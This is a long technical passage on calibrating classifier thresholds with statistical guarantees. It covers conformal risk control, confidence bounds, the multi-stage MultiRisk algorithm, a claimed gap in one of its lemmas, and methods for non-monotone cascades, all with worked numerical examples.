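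In experiments, the average risk was close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated the polyp model on 1,000 images with a 10% target, using 1,000 different random splits of the data. The average risk on the remaining images was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. For a model that labels the objects in photographs, calibrated on 4,000 images, the average was 9.96% and the standard deviation was 0.52 points.

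Integrating Hoeffding's bound on the probability of an overshoot over all overshoot sizes also gives a guarantee on the expected risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived this guarantee only for comparison and advise against using it for monotone losses. At n = 500 it requires a measured risk 2.8 points below the target, so a 5% target allows 10 errors instead of the 24 allowed by conformal risk control. Its correction shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n correction in conformal risk control.

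### An upper confidence bound under the target

Bates and colleagues designed their rule for models that return a set of answers, such as all the diagnoses that a scan might support, but it works for any threshold with a monotone risk. It replaces the measured risk with an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ), a number computed from the sample that satisfies

P(R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ)) ≥ 1 − δ at each fixed λ

The rule takes the lowest threshold such that R̂⁺ is below β there and at every higher threshold.

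The bound holds at each threshold separately, but the rule searches the whole curve. As the uniform bounds showed, such a search can normally end at a threshold where the sample happens to be misleading. Monotonicity removes this problem. Let λ* be the lowest threshold at which the true risk is at most β. λ* is unknown, but it depends on the population, not the sample. If the true risk curve is continuous, the risk at λ* is exactly β.

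The rule can exceed the target only by choosing a threshold below λ*. To do so, it needs R̂⁺ to be below β at every threshold from the chosen one upwards, including λ*. Since the true risk at λ* equals β, the bound must then have failed at λ*, and at a single fixed threshold this happens with probability at most δ. Failures at other thresholds don't by themselves push the risk over the target, because the true risk above λ* is already within it and the rule can't choose a threshold below λ* unless the bound also fails at λ*.

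This argument requires only the average loss to be monotone. The proof for conformal risk control compares the new case's loss at two thresholds, so it requires every individual loss curve to be monotone. Jazbec and colleagues state that a monotone average is enough for conformal risk control too. This matters because their early-exit networks sometimes do worse on a particular input after more computation.

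A counterexample by Angelopoulos and colleagues appears to rule this out in general. Each case's loss is decided by a separate toss of a biased coin at every threshold except the last, where it is 0. The true risk never rises, since it is flat until it drops to 0 at the last threshold. But with enough thresholds, one of the earlier ones will almost certainly have a low average loss on the sample by luck, and a new case's expected loss there is as high as at any other threshold before the last. A network with only a few exits is far from this extreme, and the average test risks that Jazbec and colleagues measured were within their targets.

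### How the confidence bounds treat variance

The number of errors the high-probability rule allows depends on which bound it uses. The bounds differ mainly in how they treat the variance of the losses.

The simple form of Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of the loss, so its margin (0.055 for 500 cases and δ = 5%) has to be wide enough for the most variable loss possible, one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At a true risk of 5%, a loss of 0 or 1 has less than a fifth of that variance.

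For losses of 0 or 1, the number of errors at a fixed threshold has a binomial distribution, which gives an exact upper bound on the risk. The bound is the largest risk at which the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors is still at least δ. The risk determines the variance, so the variance doesn't have to be estimated separately. Bates and colleagues recommend this bound whenever the loss takes only these two values.

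*Learn then Test* computes its p-values from the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which extends nearly the same precision to losses between 0 and 1. Bentkus's inequality limits the chance of a measured risk as low as the one observed to e (about 2.72) times the corresponding binomial probability. Both it and the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality treat the losses as if they were all 0 or 1, which gives the largest variance possible for their mean. The bound therefore becomes tighter when the risk is low, but not when the losses vary less than this worst case.

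An *empirical Bernstein* bound uses the variance measured on the sample. Its margin is the sample standard deviation times √(2·log(2/δ)/n), plus 7·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). The second term accounts for not knowing the true variance. With 500 cases it is 0.017, a third of a 5% target, even if the losses do not vary.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid most of this cost. For each candidate value m of the risk, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the losses will be lower than m. In the one-sided version that Bates and colleagues use, case i multiplies the gambler's money by

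1 + ν_i·(m − L_i)

The stake ν_i lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier losses. If the true risk is m, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the money has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. At δ = 5%, the gambler therefore rules out m once the money exceeds 20 times its starting value. The upper bound is the lowest m that the gambler rules out.

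When earlier losses have low variance, the gambler can stake more without risking a large setback, so the money grows quickly if the candidate risk m is too high. Suppose every case has a loss of exactly 0.03. If the gambler bets against a candidate risk of 4%, the money grows to about 130 units over 500 cases, so the gambler rules out 4%. The resulting upper bound on the risk is 3.6%.

The table compares the bounds for n = 500 and δ = 5%. The middle column shows how many errors each bound allows when the target is 5% and losses are 0 or 1. The last column shows the upper bound when every loss is 0.03.

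| Bound | Errors accepted | Upper bound at a constant cost of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | no threshold qualifies | 8.5% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8 | 4.7% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 14 | 5.0% |
| Exact binomial | 16 | does not apply |
| Betting | depends on the order of the cases | 3.6% |

The betting bound has no single entry in the middle column because its stakes depend on the losses so far. Shuffling the calibration set can therefore change the result. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, it was the tightest valid bound for every distribution they tried with losses spread between 0 and 1. For losses of exactly 0 or 1, it performed about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus. They recommend the betting bound for all bounded losses that take more than two values, though their comparison dates from 2021.

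Many statisticians would instead use the normal approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured risk. With 500 cases and a 5% target, it accepts a threshold with up to 18 errors. But if the true risk is exactly 5%, a sample has 18 or fewer errors with probability 8.6%, so the approximation fails more often than the promised 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues also found that its actual confidence can be lower than stated, particularly when the risk is small.

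### Five hundred cases and a 5% target

Each of the three counts for losses of 0 or 1 takes a short calculation:

- **Conformal risk control** accepts 24 errors, because (24 + 1)/501 is 4.99% and (25 + 1)/501 is 5.19%.
- **The exact binomial bound** accepts 16. If the true risk were 5%, a sample would have 16 or fewer errors with probability 3.4%, and 17 or fewer with probability 5.6%. Only the first is below δ.
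- **Simple Hoeffding** certifies no threshold. Its margin of 5.5 points is larger than the whole target, so even a threshold with no errors among the 500 cases fails.

The minimum sample sizes differ even more. With a 5% target and no errors in the sample, conformal risk control needs 19 cases, the exact binomial bound needs 59, and the simple Hoeffding bound needs 600.

More data narrows the difference between the first two rules. With 5,000 cases, conformal risk control allows 249 errors (4.98%) and the exact binomial bound allows 224 (4.48%). The difference in measured error rate has fallen from 1.6 points to 0.5, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

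### The true risk behind a threshold with 24 errors

With continuous scores, we can calculate exactly how the true risk varies between calibration sets. As with the DKW inequality, we only need the scores' percentiles, and the 500 calibration percentiles are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Conformal risk control sets the threshold at the 25th-highest score, which leaves 24 above it, so the true refusal rate is 1 minus that score's percentile.

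This distance follows a Beta(25, 476) distribution, a standard result for ordered uniform draws. Angelopoulos and Bates give the general form, which they credit to Vovk. If l is (n + 1)β rounded down, the success rate follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, so the error rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. Here (n + 1)β is 25.05, so l is 25.

The mean of Beta(25, 476) is 25/501, or 4.99%, and its standard deviation is 0.97 percentage points. The true risk exceeds 5% exactly when at most 24 of the 500 calibration percentiles fall in the top 5%. This has binomial probability 47.1%, so nearly half of all calibration sets produce a threshold whose true risk is above the target. The true risk exceeds 6% for about 15% of calibration sets, and lies between 3.5% and 6.7% for about 90% of them.

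With the threshold that has 16 errors, the true risk instead follows a Beta(17, 484) distribution. Its mean is 3.4%, and the true risk exceeds 5% for 3.4% of calibration sets. For losses of 0 or 1, the two rules therefore choose from the same list of thresholds and differ only in how far down the list they go.

### When to want each guarantee

The expectation guarantee suits an operator who calibrates many times and cares about the total. Suppose a provider uses the 24-error rule to set a separate refusal threshold for each of 200 customers, with 500 independent cases per customer. About 94 customers will have a true refusal rate above 5%, but the average over all 200 will be close to 4.99%. If every refusal is equally harmful and the customers send similar numbers of requests, the overshoots and undershoots largely cancel in the total harm. The 16-error rule would keep the average refusal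 rate about a third below the 5% limit, but would let more suspicious answers through.

The case for conformal risk control is strongest when data are scarce. Jazbec and colleagues applied both guarantees to image classifiers with 100 calibration cases and allowed early exits to raise the error rate by at most 5 percentage points. On average, the four networks skipped about 61% of their layers under the expectation guarantee and about 46% under the high-probability guarantee. The difference was smaller with 1,000 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that a single target is easier to explain to non-statisticians than a target combined with a tolerance δ.

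An operator who calibrates only once has no other thresholds to offset an unlucky calibration sample. If a contract or regulator limits the error to 5%, a 47% chance of exceeding that limit is hard to defend. The high-probability guarantee is the right choice here, although it leaves part of the error budget unused. With a few thousand cases, the unused part is small. As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations with δ = 10%, this took around 1,000 cases for a risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

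For losses of 0 or 1, an operator can state both guarantees for the same threshold. The 24-error threshold has an average risk of at most 5%, and by the Beta distribution, its true risk is at most 6.7% with 95% probability. An operator who can tolerate a risk of 6.7% in a bad draw can therefore use the less cautious rule.

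## How are several thresholds set one after another?

In a multi-stage chain, each threshold also determines which cases reach the later stages. Joshi and colleagues' MultiRisk algorithm sets the thresholds in stage order and gives an expectation guarantee for every stage. A simpler version, which only matches each measured risk curve to its target, has no such guarantee, and in one simulation its second risk was nearly three times the target.

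### What each stage pays for

Stage j charges a cost V_j when a case has passed all earlier stages and stage j stops it:

L_j = V_j if S₁ ≤ λ₁, …, S_{j−1} ≤ λ_{j−1} and S_j > λ_j, and 0 otherwise

With V_j = 1, this is the refusal loss from the ten invented cases. The penalty can also vary from case to case, up to a known maximum V_max that may differ between stages. For example, a provider might set the penalty at 1 for refusing an idle question and 4 for refusing an urgent one.

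A case that passes all m stages incurs a final cost V_{m+1} instead. In the language-model experiment, this cost was the unhelpfulness of the original answer. The aim is to minimize the average final cost while keeping each risk R_j at or below its target β_j.

Each case incurs exactly one of these losses. If two stages would both stop a case, it counts only toward the earlier stage's loss. The provider therefore sets priorities by choosing the order of the stages before calibration.

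### Why the order works

Raising λ_j lowers the loss of stage j but can only raise the losses of later stages and the average final cost. The provider therefore wants every threshold as low as the targets allow, and lowering the threshold at one stage never makes a later target harder to meet.

Suppose two independent scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with costs of 1 and targets of 10% and 5%. The lowest first threshold, λ₁, that meets its target is 0.90. Stage 2 then receives 90% of all cases, and λ₂ can go as low as 0.944, where it stops 5% of the total. If the provider had set λ₁ to 0.95, λ₂ could have gone only as low as 0.947.

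The general argument goes stage by stage. Let λ₁* be the lowest first threshold that meets the first target, and λ₂* the lowest second threshold that meets the second target when the first is λ₁*. Take any other pair (λ₁′, λ₂′) that meets both targets. By definition, λ₁′ cannot be below λ₁*. Lowering λ₁′ to λ₁* cannot increase the risk of stage 2, so (λ₁*, λ₂′) also meets the second target, and λ₂′ cannot be below λ₂*. The same step works for every later stage. No other choice that meets all the targets has a lower threshold at any stage, so none has a lower final cost.

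With 1,000 candidate values per stage, three stages have a billion combinations, but a provider who sets the thresholds in order checks at most 3,000 values. This shortcut depends on the form of the losses. A limit on harmful cases that pass every stage would push the thresholds down while the refusal targets push them up, and no order of calibration would remove that conflict.

### Matching each measured curve to its target

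MultiRisk-Base applies this recipe directly to the calibration set. It sets λ₁ to the lowest value at which the measured risk of stage 1 is at most β₁. With λ₁ fixed, it computes the measured risk curve of stage 2 for the cases that get through, chooses λ₂ in the same way, and continues through any remaining stages. For the ten invented cases with targets of 0.2 and 0.1, it gives λ₁ = 0.60 and λ₂ = 0.75.

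Joshi and colleagues built a simulation in which this fails badly. Each calibration set has only 20 cases. The first score is a random number between 0 and 1 for 94.5% of cases and 4.6 for the rest. The second score is a random number between 0 and 1 for 99% of cases and 90 for the rest. The scores are independent, and the loss from stopping a case equals its score at that stage. The table shows the average risks over 5,000 calibration sets.

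| | Target | MultiRisk-Base | MultiRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.23 | 0.243 | 0.085 |
| Stage 2 | 0.23 | 0.665 | 0 |

Stage 2 fails because the large costs are too rare to appear in most samples. There is a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance that none of the 20 cases has a second score of 90. In such a sample no second-stage cost is above 1, so MultiRisk-Base sets λ₂ to 1 or lower. Stage 2 then stops every new case that reaches it with a second score of 90, and each adds a cost of 90. If all cases reached stage 2, these alone would contribute 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 to the risk, almost four times the target.

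In the other 18% of samples, at least one case has a second score of 90. If such a case reaches stage 2, the measured risk is at least 90/20 = 4.5 at any threshold below 90. The algorithm then raises λ₂ to 90 and stops no cases at stage 2.

For a single stage with a rare cost M that occurs with probability p, the same reasoning gives an average risk of at least

(1 − p)ⁿ·p·M

Increasing M raises this value without limit but doesn't change most calibration sets, so MultiRisk-Base can exceed any target by any amount. More data helps because the rare cases are more likely to appear in the sample. With 500 cases, fewer than 1% of calibration sets would lack a score of 90.

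MultiRisk avoids the problem at stage 2 by adding one imaginary case with the maximum cost. That case alone contributes 90/21 = 4.3 to the average, so no threshold meets the target and stage 2 stops nothing. Stage 2 would need at least 391 calibration cases before it could stop anything.

This caution is warranted, since a provider who knew the population would also stop nothing. Any λ₁ below 4.6 gives a first risk of at least 0.055 × 4.6 = 0.253, which is over the target. With everything passing stage 1, any λ₂ below 90 gives a second risk of at least 0.9. MultiRisk still chooses a stage 1 threshold below 4.6 for the 32% of calibration sets that contain no score of 4.6. The true first risk is above the target for those sets and 0 for all others, so the average of 0.085 is within the target.

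The protection also depends on knowing V_max. A provider who replaced it with the largest cost in the sample, as Joshi and colleagues did in the language-model experiment, would usually use a value below 1 here instead of 90. Calibration would then miss the rare cases again.

### The full algorithm

MultiRisk replaces the measured risk curve of each stage with a corrected one:

C_j = (sum of the n calibration losses at stage j + V_max)/(n + 1)

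It also uses a small reduction of each target. The published formula is δ_j = (V_max − V_min)/(n + 1), where V_min is a lower bound on the cost. Setting V_min to 0 gives δ_j = V_max/(n + 1), and the proof needs this larger value. For two stages the procedure is:

1. Set λ̂₁ to the lowest λ₁ at which C₁ is at most β₁.
2. Compute an auxiliary threshold λ̃₁, the lowest λ₁ at which C₁ is at most β₁ − δ₁.
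3. Compute C₂ as if λ̃₁ were the first threshold, and set λ̂₂ to the lowest λ₂ at which C₂ is at most β₂.

The provider deploys λ̂₁ and λ̂₂ and discards λ̃₁. Because λ̃₁ has to meet a smaller target, it is at least as high as λ̂₁ and lets at least as many calibration cases through to stage 2. Stage 2 is therefore calibrated for slightly more traffic than the deployed chain will send it. If no threshold meets a target, the algorithm uses the highest allowed value. When there is only one stage, the algorithm reduces to its first step, which is the conformal risk control of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues.

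For the ten invented cases, λ̂₁ is 0.72, λ̃₁ is 0.91 and λ̂₂ is 0.90. Stage 2 then refuses none of the ten, because a single refusal would bring C₂ to 2/11, above the target of 0.1.

With more stages, the auxiliary thresholds need auxiliary thresholds of their own. The table lists the six thresholds required for three stages and the target each must meet.

| | Deployed threshold | First auxiliary copy | Second auxiliary copy |
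|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | β₁ | β₁ − δ₁ | β₁ − 2δ₁ |
| Stage 2 | β₂, with the first copy of λ₁ | β₂ − δ₂, with the second copy of λ₁ | none |
| Stage 3 | β₃, with the first copies of λ₁ and λ₂ | none | none |

A sequence of m stages requires m(m + 1)/2 thresholds, or 55 for ten stages. Finding each threshold takes one search along a decreasing curve, so the computation remains small. A provider who adds a stage later must compute more auxiliary copies, but the deployed thresholds do not change.

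Every stage must meet the conditions of conformal risk control. The cases must be exchangeable, the costs must lie between 0 and the known V_max, and the targets must be attainable, meaning that no loss exceeds β_j when all thresholds are at their highest allowed values. The scores must also be finite.

### The proof for two stages

Like the proof for one stage, the proof for several stages relies on *symmetric* thresholds. These treat all n + 1 cases alike, but nobody can compute them in practice.

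For a target b, let s(b) be the lowest λ₁ at which the average stage-1 loss of all n + 1 cases is at most b. The corrected curve C₁ has V_max in place of the new case's loss, so it lies above the true average by

(V_max − loss of the new case)/(n + 1)

This difference lies between 0 and δ₁, so the lowest λ₁ at which C₁ is at most b is between s(b) and s(b − δ₁).

MultiRisk uses this fact twice. At the target β₁, it shows that λ̂₁ is at most s(β₁ − δ₁). At the target β₁ − δ₁, it shows that λ̃₁ is at least s(β₁ − δ₁). Writing s for this one symmetric threshold gives

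λ̂₁ ≤ s ≤ λ̃₁

The second target then follows in three steps.

1. Let t be the lowest λ₂ at which the average stage-2 loss of all n + 1 cases is at most β₂ when the first threshold is s. Both s and t are symmetric so, as with one stage, the new case's expected loss L₂(s, t) is at most β₂.
2. The computed threshold λ̂₂ is at least t. Its curve C₂ uses λ̃₁, which lets through at least as many cases as s, and it charges the imaginary case the maximum cost. C₂ is therefore nowhere below the average that defines t.
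3. L₂ rises with the first threshold and falls with the second. Since λ̂₁ ≤ s and λ̂₂ ≥ t, the new case's loss L₂(λ̂₁, λ̂₂) is at most L₂(s, t).

Taking expectations shows that the second risk is at most β₂ on average. For longer chains, Joshi and colleagues repeat the construction. Each stage has an increasing sequence of thresholds that alternate between computable and symmetric.

### Ninety-nine cases and two targets

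Suppose a provider has 99 calibration cases, assigns a penalty of 1 to every refusal, and sets targets of 10% and 5%. No scores are tied. With V_min set to 0, both δ₁ and δ₂ equal 1/100.

| Threshold | Condition | Refusals allowed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| λ̂₁ | (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10 | 9 of 99 |
| λ̃₁ | (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.09 | 8 of 99 |
| λ̂₂ | (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05 | 4 of the 91 cases at or below λ̃₁ |

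The deployed λ̂₁ is the tenth-highest first score, and λ̃₁ is the ninth-highest. With λ̂₁, 90 of the 99 calibration cases reach stage 2. The case at λ̃₁ was used to calibrate stage 2, but the deployed first stage refuses it. Stage 2 therefore refuses either three or four cases in the sample.

Each of the 100 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so we can find the true average risks by counting. Stage 1 refuses the new case if and only if its first score is among the ten highest of the 100, so the first risk is exactly 10%.

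If the new case passes stage 1, eight calibration cases lie above λ̃₁, which leaves 92 cases including the new one. Stage 2 refuses the new case when its second score is among the five highest of these 92. The cases with the ninth- and tenth-highest first scores may take up to two of those five places, and neither can be a new case that passed stage 1. Between three and five of the 100 choices of new case lead to a refusal at stage 2, so the second risk is between 3% and 5%. If the two scores are independent, it is 4.9%.

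As with a single threshold, these are only averages: the true first-stage refusal rate is above 10% for about 46% of calibration sets.

MultiRisk-Base allows the same nine and four refusals here, since 10/99 and 5/99 are just over the targets. With one more calibration case, it allows ten refusals at stage 1, and the first risk becomes 11/101, or 10.9%. When all costs are 1, the imaginary case changes the number of allowed refusals by at most one per stage. In the simulation with rare costs, the same correction was equivalent to 90 ordinary refusals.

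### Whether the auxiliary thresholds are necessary

For losses of this form, risk control does not require the auxiliary thresholds and reduced targets, although Joshi and colleagues describe them as essential. A shorter argument shows that the guarantee still holds when the provider calibrates stage 2 with λ̂₁ itself, as long as every stage includes the imaginary case.

The new case can have a loss at stage 2 only if it passes stage 1. When it passes, its stage-1 loss at λ̂₁ is 0, so adding it to the calibration cases leaves the total loss at λ̂₁ unchanged. The lowest threshold that keeps the total within the allowance is then the same for n cases as for n + 1, so λ̂₁ equals s whenever the new case passes. In the example with 99 cases, adding a new case that scores below the tenth-highest score leaves that score tenth-highest.

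When the new case passes stage 1, stage 2 has therefore used a symmetric first threshold, and the one-stage proof applies directly. When the new case fails stage 1, its second loss is 0, which can't raise the average. The argument extends to any number of stages because a case that reaches stage j has a loss of 0 at every earlier stage.

Leaving out the auxiliary threshold has a small benefit. With 99 cases, only the tenth-highest case can then take one of the five places, so the second risk is between 4% and 5% instead of between 3% and 5%. The simpler rule never sets a higher threshold than MultiRisk, so its average final cost is never higher either. But the simpler rule depends on the loss being exactly 0 at every stage a case passes. If a case could incur a loss at stage 1 and still continue to stage 2, the auxiliary thresholds might be needed.

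The same argument limits how far MultiRisk-Base can overshoot. Its condition, that the sum of the losses divided by n is at most β_j, is identical to the corrected condition with the slightly larger target

β_j + (V_max − β_j)/(n + 1)

The average risk of MultiRisk-Base at each stage is therefore at most this value. With 500 cases, losses of at most 1 and a 5% target, the bound is 5.19%. In the simulation with 20 cases and a maximum loss of 90, the bound at stage 2 is 4.5, and the observed risk of 0.665 is well below it. How far the bound exceeds the target depends mainly on the size of V_max relative to n. Joshi and colleagues likewise recommend either algorithm when n is large relative to the losses, and MultiRisk when n is small and the risk must stay within the target.

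### An error in one lemma

The published proof has a gap in the step that encloses the computable threshold between symmetric ones. Lemma 5.9 in the January 2026 version of *MultiRisk* states that the corrected curve exceeds the true average by at most (V_max − V_min)/(n + 1). The justification is that the new case's loss always lies between V_min and V_max, but V_min is a lower bound on the *cost*. The loss is 0 whenever the stage does not stop the case, which is below V_min if V_min is positive.

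A small example shows the problem. Suppose every refusal incurs a loss of 1, so V_min and V_max are both 1 and the published δ₁ is 0. The three calibration scores are 1, 2 and 3, the new case has a score of 0, and the target is 0.5.

- The corrected curve allows one refusal among the three calibration cases, because (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The computed threshold is 2.
- The symmetric average allows two refusals among the four cases, because 2/4 = 0.5. The symmetric threshold is 1.

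According to the lemma, the computed threshold should be at most the symmetric threshold for the target 0.5 − δ₁. Here δ₁ = 0, so the target is still 0.5 and the inequality would require 2 ≤ 1, which is false. With V_min set to 0, δ₁ becomes 1/4 and the target becomes 0.25. The symmetric threshold for that target is 2, so the inequality holds.

Setting V_min to 0 in the reduction fixes the risk-control proof for any number of stages. The experiments do not need rerunning, because Joshi and colleagues used V_min = 0 for the language model, and the costs in the simulation can be arbitrarily close to 0.

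The guarantee also holds with the published δ_j, although the published proof does not establish it. With two stages, the auxiliary threshold is still at least λ̂₁, so using it can only raise λ̂₂ above the value from the simpler rule, which already meets the target. With more stages, a new case that passes the deployed thresholds also passes all the higher auxiliary copies, so each copy equals a symmetric threshold whenever the later losses matter. A provider who has already calibrated with a positive V_min therefore does not need to recalibrate.

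### How much of each target goes unused

Joshi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the risks. Under additional conditions, the average risk at stage j is at least

β_j − A_j/(n + 1)

The constant A_j does not depend on n, so the unused part of the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for one threshold. But A_j grows quickly with the number of stages.

The growth comes from the distance between the symmetric versions of each threshold. At the second stage, the proof bounds the number of cases that lie between two versions of the first threshold, because those cases reach stage 2 under one version but not the other. Each one lowers the first risk curve by at least V_min/(n + 1) as the threshold passes its score. Since the targets of the two versions differ by only a few multiples of 1/(n + 1), few cases can lie between the two thresholds. Each of these cases can change the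 second risk by up to V_max/(n + 1). From the third stage on, the errors from all earlier stages add up.

The published constants use the reduction from Lemma 5.9, so they need recomputing. When all stages have the same cost limits, following the same proof with δ_j = V_max/(n + 1) gives

A_j = 2V_max + h_j, where h₁ = 0 and h_{j+1} = (1 + r)·h_j + 3r·V_max

Here r is the ratio V_max/V_min, and V_min is the true lower bound on the cost, except in the reduction of the targets, where it is taken as 0. For one stage, A₁ is 2V_max, the same as for conformal risk control. The next table uses an example from the paper, with costs between 0.5 and 1. The last column shows how far below the target the risk could be with 500 calibration cases.

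| Stage | Published A_j | Recomputed A_j | Recomputed shortfall at n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8 | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 17.5 | 26 | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 53.5 | 80 | 16.0 points |

Each additional stage roughly triples the constant. With 500 cases and a target of 10%, the bound is informative for three stages but not for the fourth. If every cost is exactly 1, the recomputed constants are 2, 5, 11 and 23, so they roughly double.

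These are worst cases, and the real shortfall can be much smaller. In the example with 99 cases, the recomputed lower bound for stage 2 is 5% − 5/100, or 0, but direct counting showed that the second risk is at least 3%.

The lower bound needs stronger assumptions than the guarantee. The scores must be continuous, so that the risk curves have no large jumps, and the targets must remain attainable after all the reductions. Every cost must also be at least some positive V_min, because otherwise any number of zero-cost cases could lie between two copies of a threshold.

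When costs can be 0, Joshi and colleagues suggest adding a small constant ε to all of them. This keeps the guarantee but makes the lower bound much weaker. With costs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the ratio r is 101 and A₂ is about 308. The provider would need roughly 31,000 cases to bring A₂/(n + 1) down to one percentage point.

Another condition cannot hold as written when there are two or more stages. It requires every case to have a loss above β_j at stage j when all thresholds are at their lowest allowed values. Every case would then have to score above the lowest λ₁ to meet the condition at stage 1, but at or below it to reach stage 2. But the proof uses the condition only to ensure that the average loss over the n + 1 cases starts above the target, so that the stage can use up its budget. A typical sample can meet this weaker requirement at every stage, and the lower bound then holds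 apart from a small term for the samples that do not.

Joshi and colleagues prove separately that their thresholds bring the average final cost close to the best achievable value. Meeting every target almost exactly does not guarantee this. For example, a first threshold that is too high for half of all calibration sets and too low for the other half can have an average risk of exactly β₁ at any sample size without approaching λ₁*.

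## What other procedures calibrate several thresholds, and when are they needed?

MultiRisk works when each stage has its own loss limit and its loss falls as its own threshold rises. Many cascades have a single limit on the error of the whole system, and that error can rise or fall when an early threshold changes. The most general alternative is to test every combination of thresholds as a hypothesis. But with 500 calibration cases and a million combinations, a combination can make at most 2 errors on those cases and still pass the test for a 5% error target. Other methods allow more errors by using the structure of a particular cascade.

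### Errors that rise and fall with an early threshold

*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade that answers yes-or-no questions about documents, such as whether a review mentions a billing problem. A small language model first reads a short extract. If its score is below λ₁, the same model reads the full document, and if its new score is below λ₂, a large reference model decides. A high score here means confidence, not a suspected problem, so raising a threshold sends more documents to the next stage.

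An error here is a disagreement with the reference model. Raising λ₂ only replaces the small model's answers with the reference model's, so the error can't increase, but raising λ₁ replaces one of the small model's answers with another, which may be better or worse.

Suppose there are two documents, and stage 2 accepts whatever reaches it. The small model gets document A right from the extract, with a score of 0.8, but wrong from the full text. It gets document B wrong from the extract, with a score of 0.6, but right from the full text. With λ₁ at 0.5, stage 1 answers both and makes one error, on B. At 0.7, B moves to stage 2 and there are no errors. At 0.9, A also moves to stage 2 and there is one error, on A.

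The proof for conformal risk control breaks down here, because it needs the loss of every case to be monotone.

### Conformal risk control on a finite grid

In the coin-toss counterexample described earlier, only the last threshold is safe. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out the resulting risk exactly. If m thresholds have a true risk of p, and each has a probability q of meeting the target on the sample by luck, the expected loss on a new case is

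p·(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)

With a target of 10%, a true risk of 20% and 100 calibration cases, a threshold qualifies if at most 9 cases have a loss, which happens with probability 0.23%. The expected loss is 4.2% with 100 such thresholds and 18.1% with 1,000, and it passes the 10% target at 297. With 500 calibration cases, it would take more than a billion thresholds to exceed the target, because the chance that a threshold qualifies shrinks exponentially with the sample size.

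Aldirawi and colleagues prove a general bound for any losses between 0 and B on a grid of m thresholds. The expected loss under the usual rule is at most the target plus

D(m, n) = B·√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2·√(2n·log(2m)))

The measured risk at the chosen threshold is within the target, so the true risk exceeds the target by at most the largest gap between measured and true risk on the grid. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that the average of this largest gap is at most D.

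The theorem requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. It also requires the true risk at the last threshold on the grid to be within the target. This is weaker than the usual condition that every individual loss at that threshold is within the target.

For 101 thresholds and 500 cases, D is 8.0 percentage points if B is 1. A provider can recover exact control by first subtracting D from the target, but this would make a 5% target negative. With 100 thresholds, a 5% target stays above zero after the subtraction only if there are more than about 1,270 cases, and keeping half of it takes about 5,100. Replacing the published bound with a standard bound on the average of a maximum reduces D from 8.0 to 6.8 points, which would still make a 5% target negative.

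No analysis can remove this excess entirely, because Aldirawi and colleagues construct populations for which the rule exceeds the target by at least a constant times √(log m/n), once n is large enough. This lower bound applies to the conformal rule, so another way of choosing thresholds could do better. If each loss changes gradually with the threshold, a second theorem shows that the excess doesn't depend on the grid size. This theorem doesn't apply to a refusal loss, which jumps from 1 to 0 as the threshold passes a case's score.

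An older remedy is to replace each loss with its largest value at that threshold or any higher one. The new loss is monotone, so the original guarantee applies, but the chosen threshold can be far more conservative than necessary. Aldirawi and colleagues compared the remedies on an object detector, using 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 0.33. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many.

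| Method | Splits with test risk above target | Average number of detections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted conformal risk control | 48% | 5.1 |
| Largest loss at any higher threshold | 2% | 12.6 |
| Target reduced by D | 1% | 8.7 |

The 48% is consistent with an expectation guarantee, since the average risk was close to the target. The 1% does not confirm the theorem, because exact control requires the true risk at the last threshold to be below the reduced target. D is 0.037 in this experiment, so the reduced target is about 0.29, but the measured risk at the last threshold was about 0.32.

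### Every combination as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test*, described earlier for a grid of single thresholds, avoids the problem because it doesn't require the risk curve to have a particular shape. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to several thresholds and several risks by testing, for each combination of thresholds, the hypothesis that at least one risk is above its target. The test computes a p-value for each risk and keeps the largest.

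Using the largest p-value requires no correction for the number of risks. If a combination of thresholds violates the target for some risk, the p-value for that risk is below δ with probability at most δ, and the largest p-value can be below δ only if that one is too.

Testing many combinations requires a correction. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of certifying at least one unsafe combination. If a procedure keeps this rate at or below δ, all certified combinations are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The provider can then use the same calibration data to pick any of them, such as the cheapest. This is useful in a cascade where several combinations meet the same error target at very different costs.

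The simplest procedure, the Bonferroni correction, uses the same δ/N limit on p-values as for a single threshold, but N is now the number of combinations of threshold values. With 101 values for each of three thresholds, N is 1,030,301. The next table shows how many errors the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value allows among 500 cases, for a 5% target and δ = 5%.

| Thresholds set together | Combinations | Largest p-value allowed | Errors allowed |
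|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed setting) | 1 | 0.05 | 14 |
| One | 101 | 0.0005 | 9 |
| Two | 10,201 | 0.000005 | 5 |
| Three | 1,030,301 | 0.00000005 | 2 |

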